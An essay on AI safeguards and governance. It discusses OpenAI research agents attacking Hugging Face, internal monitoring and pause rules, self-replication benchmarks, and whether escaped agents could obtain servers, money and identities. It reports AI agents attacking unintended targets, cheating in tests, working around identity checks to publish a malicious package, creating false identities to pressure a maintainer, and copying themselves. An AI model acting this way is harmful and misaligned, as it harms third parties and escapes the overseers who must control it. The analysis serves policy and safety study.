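Unlike access restrictions, refusal training stays with the model wherever it runs. But it mostly teaches a model to turn down a person's harmful request, and nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which refuses almost all of the advanced requests in OpenAI's evaluation, took part in the attack. That version may not have been quite the same as the one customers use, because *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test.

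### Models that stay inside the company

Developers remove safeguards during tests to learn what a criminal could do after getting past them. OpenAI says in its technical report on the attack that it tests hacking ability without the blocking classifiers, whether or not it plans to release the model. Anthropic's November results for Claude Opus 5.5 include a score of 67.6 per cent on a hacking benchmark "without safeguards". The practice has continued since the summer's intrusions. Banning it would leave developers guessing how dangerous their models were.

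Keeping a model from the public does not remove the danger inside the company. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of a model called Astra because it had reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The delay protected the public from people who might have misused Astra, but OpenAI's staff could still run it. A model with no outside users is the safest kind as far as misuse is concerned, but the risk from misalignment depends on which networks the model can reach and who is watching it.

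Some evidence suggests that testing a model is itself risky. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the UK AI Security Institute examined five leading models in hacking tests and found that all of them tried to cheat, in 8 to 14 per cent of cases. In about half of its cheating runs, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than the intended target. The institute considers these rates a lower bound. However, an attempt to cheat inside a sealed test does not harm outsiders.

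### A comparison with the company's own leaders

Some AI safety researchers have noticed a similar gap for people. They distinguish two dangers, both called misuse. Terrorists or other weak groups might use AI to do far more damage than they could before, and refusal training and limits on users help prevent this. People who are already powerful, such as the head of an AI company, might use AI to take control of a country. Limits on users do almost nothing to prevent that, because a chief executive does not have to steal the model or trick it. The company has authorised its chief executive to use it, and the staff who maintain the safeguards take orders from the chief executive.

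One objection is that a well-trained model might refuse the chief executive too. Someone plotting a coup would then need a version without refusal training, and the company could require several people to approve access to it. These safeguards would help against an openly criminal plan, but less against abuses that look like routine work, such as searching surveillance records for a government's critics.

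The argument only partly applies to a misaligned model. Like the chief executive, the model is already inside the company, so vetting never applies to it. But the chief executive can order staff to turn off a monitor, while the model can only try to disable or evade it. Classifiers and monitoring that stay on inside the company could stop a model even where they would not stop the chief executive. It is less certain how long they would stay on, since OpenAI's agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service before they reached Hugging Face.

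Refusal training has the opposite pattern. It may obstruct a chief executive whose plan needs the model's help, because the model can refuse. But if a misaligned model has chosen a harmful plan, the training has already failed to prevent that choice, and the model can carry out part of the plan alone.

Rules that stop any one person or account from switching off the monitoring would help against both human misuse and a model acting on its own. The company's leaders are potential allies against the model, though, because they generally want to prevent a break-in. After July 2026, OpenAI's leaders had strong commercial and legal reasons to do so.

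### Whether the customers' safeguards would have worked

If OpenAI and Anthropic are right that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked the 2026 intrusions, the safeguards were sound but the developers were not using them in those cases.

OpenAI's claim about its classifiers is probably true but not very informative. The company found that the classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in ExploitGym, the hacking test, as unsafe. But every ExploitGym task asks for a working attack, so a filter that blocks attacks would have blocked the assigned work along with the attack on Hugging Face, leaving OpenAI with no test. Anthropic has similar evidence for Fable 5, whose classifiers kept it from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. That supports Anthropic's claim about customers, but the company could not leave such classifiers on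 while measuring how well a model hacks.

A tester needs a check that allows the assigned attack and stops any other. Auto-review comes closer to this. In OpenAI's early experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tried it on. But OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran these experiments, and the agents had no chance to adapt to the reviewer.

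OpenAI has since widened its use of AI systems to check the written reasoning and actions of its internal agents for deception, cheating and attempts to get round security. Before the attack, it applied this monitoring mainly to staff who used models for programming, not to research runs. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

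The new pause rule may matter more than the earlier warning. After the alert in June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would need a reason to continue. But the rule is OpenAI's own, and the company can relax it if too many false alarms slow its research.

The invented example of joint failure shows how much depends on internal use. There, one instrument that failed only 30 per cent of the time against unintended harm cut joint failure from 6.6 to 2.2 per cent. Suppose that access restrictions work this well for customers, but that half of unintended harm comes from models inside their developers, where the restrictions are off and always fail. The joint failure rate is then

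0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1 × 0.9³ × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.047

or 4.7 per cent. More than half of the improvement has gone, although the safeguards on the public product are as good as before.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos

Vetting can also fail to keep people out. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, cites Bloomberg's reporting that a handful of users in a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's naming habits that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data.

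Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the hackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that attackers had also compromised. Anthropic's vetting of its partners could do little about weaknesses in the outside tools its suppliers used.

The group reportedly avoided hacking and asked the model for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The known harm was slight, but the access continued for about two weeks before the press reported it, and a group with worse aims might have got in the same way. David Lindner, Contrast Security's chief information security officer, thought a leak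 was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

This weakens one premise of the argument that the instruments would fail together, which is that they work well when a person is behind the act. It also makes vetting look less promising against an agent. The Discord group got in by using a contractor's access and making a good guess about an address. Three months later, OpenAI's agents used much the same approach with credentials they found online.

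### Hugging Face's refused requests

Classifiers can also block people who are trying to limit the damage. After the July attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, which meant sending the models real attack commands and malicious code. The commercial models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

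Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the records never left the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

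The episode strongly supports combining classifiers with vetting. A classifier that receives only attack code cannot determine why someone sent it, and vetting can supply that information. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. But approval takes time, and a small company that has never needed such access will probably not have it when an attack begins.

It also shows a limit of access restrictions. Z.ai could not have refused a request from Hugging Face or a criminal, or detected that a copy had begun to misbehave, because the model was running on someone else's machines. In July the attacking agents ran without safeguards, while the defenders were subject to them. That was partly bad luck, but it could easily happen again, because developers test models' hacking ability with the filters off and sell the models to the public with them on.

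### Rules on internal use

Few rules clearly apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may cover models that their developers never release, and that companies cannot assume that it doesn't. The attack on Hugging Face prompted the question because the research model had not been released. If Andrš is right, OpenAI's duties under the Act would not depend on whether it had customers for the model.

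The most direct American rule is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models, and to send summaries of their assessments of internal-use risks to the state. The law applies whether or not anyone intended harm, but it counts an incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company could comply fully and still have an intrusion on the scale of July's.

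SB 53 also leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting developers to design their own practices while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Much of that research would happen inside the companies, possibly with models that are never released to the public.

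The United States has no comparable federal law in force. The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill, and it would not cover a research model like OpenAI's, even outside testing, because OpenAI did not offer the model to anyone. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the attack also led lawmakers to press for mandatory tests before deployment. Those tests would come too late to prevent harm during development, and a company might never have to run them on a model it did not plan to deploy.

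Others want rules that apply before a model is released. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must address risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This could give officials information about powerful models before their release, but disclosure alone would still let each developer decide which safeguards to turn off.

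## Whether an agent with no human behind it can obtain identity, money and computing power

An escaped copy of a model would need to obtain its own computing power, unlike a model misbehaving inside its developer's company. Escape is therefore the case in which know-your-customer (KYC) rules and export controls have the best chance of stopping a system that nobody directs.

In tests, AI agents have become fairly good at obtaining servers and copying themselves onto them. On the real internet, agents have struggled to raise money, though one did open the account it was trying to get.

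### Why an escaped agent needs servers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's computers throughout the attack. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, points out in *On the Loose*, an essay on the site Hyperdimensional, that someone could have found the machines and cut the power if everything else had failed. The agents did not copy their weights elsewhere or look for other computers, although both would have made sense if they had been trying to survive a shutdown.

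Ball thinks some agents will inevitably end up running on computers that no human can simply switch off. Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a leading language model needs a lot of computation, and somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity. Ball considers this the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI. Most other limits would have to come from people and institutions.

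Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what it would take for an agent to pay its own way. Its expected revenue over some period, E[R], must at least cover its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(fees) + C(retries)

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, making payments, and repeating failed attempts.

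An agent that meets this condition can still be easy to stop. If it runs on a single server, or under a single account that depends on an identity check, whoever controls the server or account can shut it down, however much money it has. Qu and colleagues therefore add the condition that, for lasting survival, new copies must start faster than people shut down old ones.

An escaped agent could rent a server, break into one, or run on one that a person provides. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules mainly obstruct renting. They do little to stop a break-in, because the server's owner has already passed the checks. Export controls have the same weakness, because the chips are already in place when the agent finds them.

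### Unauthorised agents inside AI companies

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with introducing "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in 2024. METR used the term for agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

In early 2026 METR studied whether the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

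According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR had small deployments in mind, in which an agent could take roughly as much computing power as the employee it was working for could use, and could hide this from casual oversight. The agent would probably do this to finish a task. Developers usually give agents a limited budget, and an agent that runs out may be able to finish only by finding more. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular OpenAI model, but the account it had been given was out of credit. It searched online, found someone offering a different model for free, and used that. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

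Leaving the company would be harder, because a closed model would have to take its weights with it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people must approve access to the weights. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta. Such a rule was presumably meant to stop thieves and dishonest employees, but it obstructs a model just as well, since the model would have to deceive or persuade a second person to approve access.

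METR's findings date from February and March, and METR warned that sturdier rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. The July attack only partly tests that forecast because, although it went well beyond a minimal deployment, OpenAI had launched the agents itself and was able to stop them.

### Tests of copying and spreading

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the steps of self-replication separately. Its tasks include passing a financial service's know-your-customer (KYC) checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of its 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 per cent.

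The models were best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto the new servers and keeping access to them. This is a concern for anyone who relies on identity checks, which are supposed to block those early steps. However, the tasks are simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had also seen no model try to replicate without being prompted.

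Air and colleagues put an agent on one machine and a web application with a single security flaw on another. They told the agent to break into the second machine, find login details and install a working copy of a model there, all in one run. The run counted as a success if the copy answered a request. The Qwen models copied their own weights, but the closed models had no access to theirs, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model.

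| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months. Refusals lowered the overall rates considerably, especially for GPT-5.4, but they provide little reassurance about a system that nobody directs, because a model that has already set out to copy itself has no human request to refuse.

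Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each through a different flaw. The run took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first instruction.

That run shows that a chain is possible, but not that it is likely. In a larger set of trials, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 19 per cent of the time at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third, excluding refusals. With one attempt at each step, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001), though an agent with time to spare would try more than once.

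The targets were also easy. They had no firewalls or intrusion detection, which a real company would normally use, and each stored login details where an intruder could find them. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack. A real target would also need powerful graphics chips, which only a small share of the servers exposed to the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers that have both these chips and flaws that these models can exploit.

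Speed is unlikely to limit the agent's spread. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. If the number of copies doubled every hour, there would be more than a thousand after ten hours. In Qu and colleagues' terms, new copies would easily outpace shutdowns until the agent ran out of suitable machines. Repairing flaws on servers with powerful chips might therefore limit this kind of spread more than checking who rents the servers.

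An agent does not need to steal weights if it uses an open-weight model. In some runs, agents downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Two-person approval inside an AI company does not restrict access to such a model. According to outside data cited by AISI, open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025, so an agent that uses one gives up some ability.

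While these scores were rising, two leading developers reduced the role of self-replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's current policy no longer includes it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release, as Air and colleagues note. Both companies can still test for it, but those parts of their policies no longer require them to act on a high score.

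### Earning enough to rent a server

An agent that doesn't break into a server has to pay for one. Qwen3.6-27B needs a single chip, which Air and colleagues say rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two more powerful chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Running continuously for a week would therefore cost $168 to $336 for the smaller model and $840 to $1,344 for the larger one.

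Agents have earned sums of roughly this size, though the evidence is thin. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, which would cover the cheapest server but almost nothing else. The figure comes from a LinkedIn post. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which agents attempted real freelance projects in fields such as animation and architecture. Leading agents completed about 2.5 per cent of them to an acceptable standard.

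In a more direct trial, testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in four runs, 80,000 Hours reports. Another company, Andon Labs, put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

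These results conflict with AISI's finding that models are relatively good at obtaining money. The most likely explanation is that AISI's tasks had a defined goal and a clear test of whether the model had reached it, while a real market has neither. The trials with real money are better evidence of whether an agent could support itself, but there have been very few of them, and developers have since released stronger models.

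Starting capital may matter more than income. The $5,000 that Opus 4.7 failed to increase would have paid for a server for the smaller Qwen model for 15 to 30 weeks. An agent that never earned anything could therefore run for months on a gift of that size. The web shop whose owner has died is even better off, because it already has an income.

Ball expects many independent agents to turn to crime, because they would compete for online piecework until the pay barely covered their running costs, and theft or blackmail would often pay better. Qu and colleagues expect something similar even of an agent built for a harmless purpose, if it keeps adjusting its methods to make the most money. These agents do not yet exist, and Ball is very unsure how common they would be or how much of their work would be criminal.

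Banks' identity checks may not do much to limit independent agents' funds. Qu and colleagues expect these agents to use cryptocurrency, because anyone with a wallet's key can control it without verifying a name. The authorities would then have to act where the agents spend their money. Qu and colleagues recommend watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental and adding obstacles to fully automated purchases. They also suggest that courts should be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds, but this would be difficult if no bank or other company held them.

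### The phone number that Claude could not buy

In one of the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, an identity check worked as intended and still failed to stop an agent. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to Anthropic, the model needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address.

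Claude could not find a free phone number, so it tried to raise the money to buy one. According to Anthropic's later, fuller assessment, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. When this failed, Claude found a free email provider that did not require a phone number. PyPI had not blocked that provider, so Claude opened a PyPI account and published the malicious package.

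The phone requirement stopped Claude at the provider that imposed it. It failed as a safeguard because another provider offered the same service without that requirement. PyPI could have refused addresses from the second provider too, but it would have needed a complete and current list of all such services.

A small calculation with invented figures shows how demanding this is. Suppose that 20 companies sell a service that an agent needs, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of applying an identity check properly. If they act independently, the chance that all of them do so is

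0.95²⁰ = 0.36

or 36 per cent. In the remaining 64 per cent of cases, at least one company would serve the agent, and a patient agent can keep looking until it finds that company. An average level of compliance that would please most regulators may therefore stop very few agents.

Checks are more promising for servers than for email. An email account costs its provider almost nothing, so many companies give accounts away. Few would give a stranger a server that costs several dollars an hour, and the need to pay is also a barrier, as it was for Claude with the phone number. There are also fewer server companies to supervise. But the proposed American cloud identification rule would not cover foreign providers that do not resell American services, and an agent can rent a server abroad as easily as in its own country.

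This was a single run, and Claude repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted that explanation in July, but has since concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on and that its behaviour was reckless. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, Claude hardly changed its behaviour and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It would therefore be unwise to assume that an agent would give up more easily if it knew the phone number and payment services were real.

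Agents can also create false identities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes hacking tests in July 2026 in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access and had the developers' filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

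The false names satisfied GitHub, which hosted the project, but not a person who examined what was on offer. One agent also left behind accounts with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used the accounts. A check at account opening would not have caught this, because the later agents never opened one. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It could not be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert because they were on its own machines.

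### Human accomplices

A human accomplice can supply what an escaped agent lacks, including a legal name, a bank account and someone who can appear in person. That makes identity checks easier to pass, but it also means there is a person whom the police can question and a court can punish. How much this helps enforcement depends on what the accomplice knew.

Ball has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release groups of self-supporting agents. Some see it as a kind of performance art, while others are convinced that mere computation can never be dangerous. If one of their agents later robbed a hospital, they would have intended the release but not the robbery, so a prosecutor would probably have to argue recklessness.

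A law against releasing such agents would remove much of this difficulty, because the release would be the crime. Ball opposes a complete ban on independent agents, arguing that it would shut law-abiding agents out of honest work and push them towards crime, much as drug prohibition worsened some of the harms of the drug trade. That objection is weaker against a law aimed at the people who release the agents. Those people can be deterred by the threat of punishment, and some of them are apparently willing to discuss their plans.

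Other developers may remain traceable because they want to profit from their agents. Qu and colleagues describe several ways in which a developer might share money with copies of an agent. If all the copies use one wallet, the developer can take the profits and can also cut off the copies' funding. If each copy keeps its own money, the developer loses both the income and the control. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. These would also be the easiest to investigate, since the payments lead back to a person who benefits. Agents released by people who want nothing in return would be the hardest to trace.

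Hired helpers, such as the people who run errands through RentAHuman, pose a different problem because their criminal liability can depend on what they know. Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that deals in drugs through human couriers. A courier who knows what is in the parcel has the intent that criminal law requires, whether a person or an agent gave the order, but someone who rents a server for a stranger, believing it is for a small business, may have committed no crime.

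Even an innocent helper gives investigators something to work with. A cloud provider that traces an attack to the helper's account can close it, and the helper can explain who asked for it and how the money arrived. The agent then has to find another person. Suppose that it depends on ten accounts, each in a different helper's name, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being lost in a given month because the helper backs out or the provider becomes suspicious. The chance that all ten last three months is

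0.9³⁰ = 0.04

or 4 per cent. But the agent loses only about one account a month at first, so it can keep going if it recruits one new helper a month. KYC rules would slow it down without necessarily stopping it. Each attempt to recruit someone also carries a risk of exposure, as AISI's case shows, because the person may refuse and tell others.

Agents with no human behind them seem to be very rare for now. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that fully self-supporting agents did not yet exist. Even the huge number of agent accounts on Moltbook had people behind them, so an investigator would have had someone to look for.

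The dead owner's web shop may be closer to how this first happens, since the agent doesn't have to escape or fake an identity. The owner passed the identity check honestly, and his account stayed open after he died. A provider that checked customers' identities only at sign-up would never notice his death, but one that asked every customer to reconfirm each year would have a good chance of discovering it, unless the agent had learned to answer for him.
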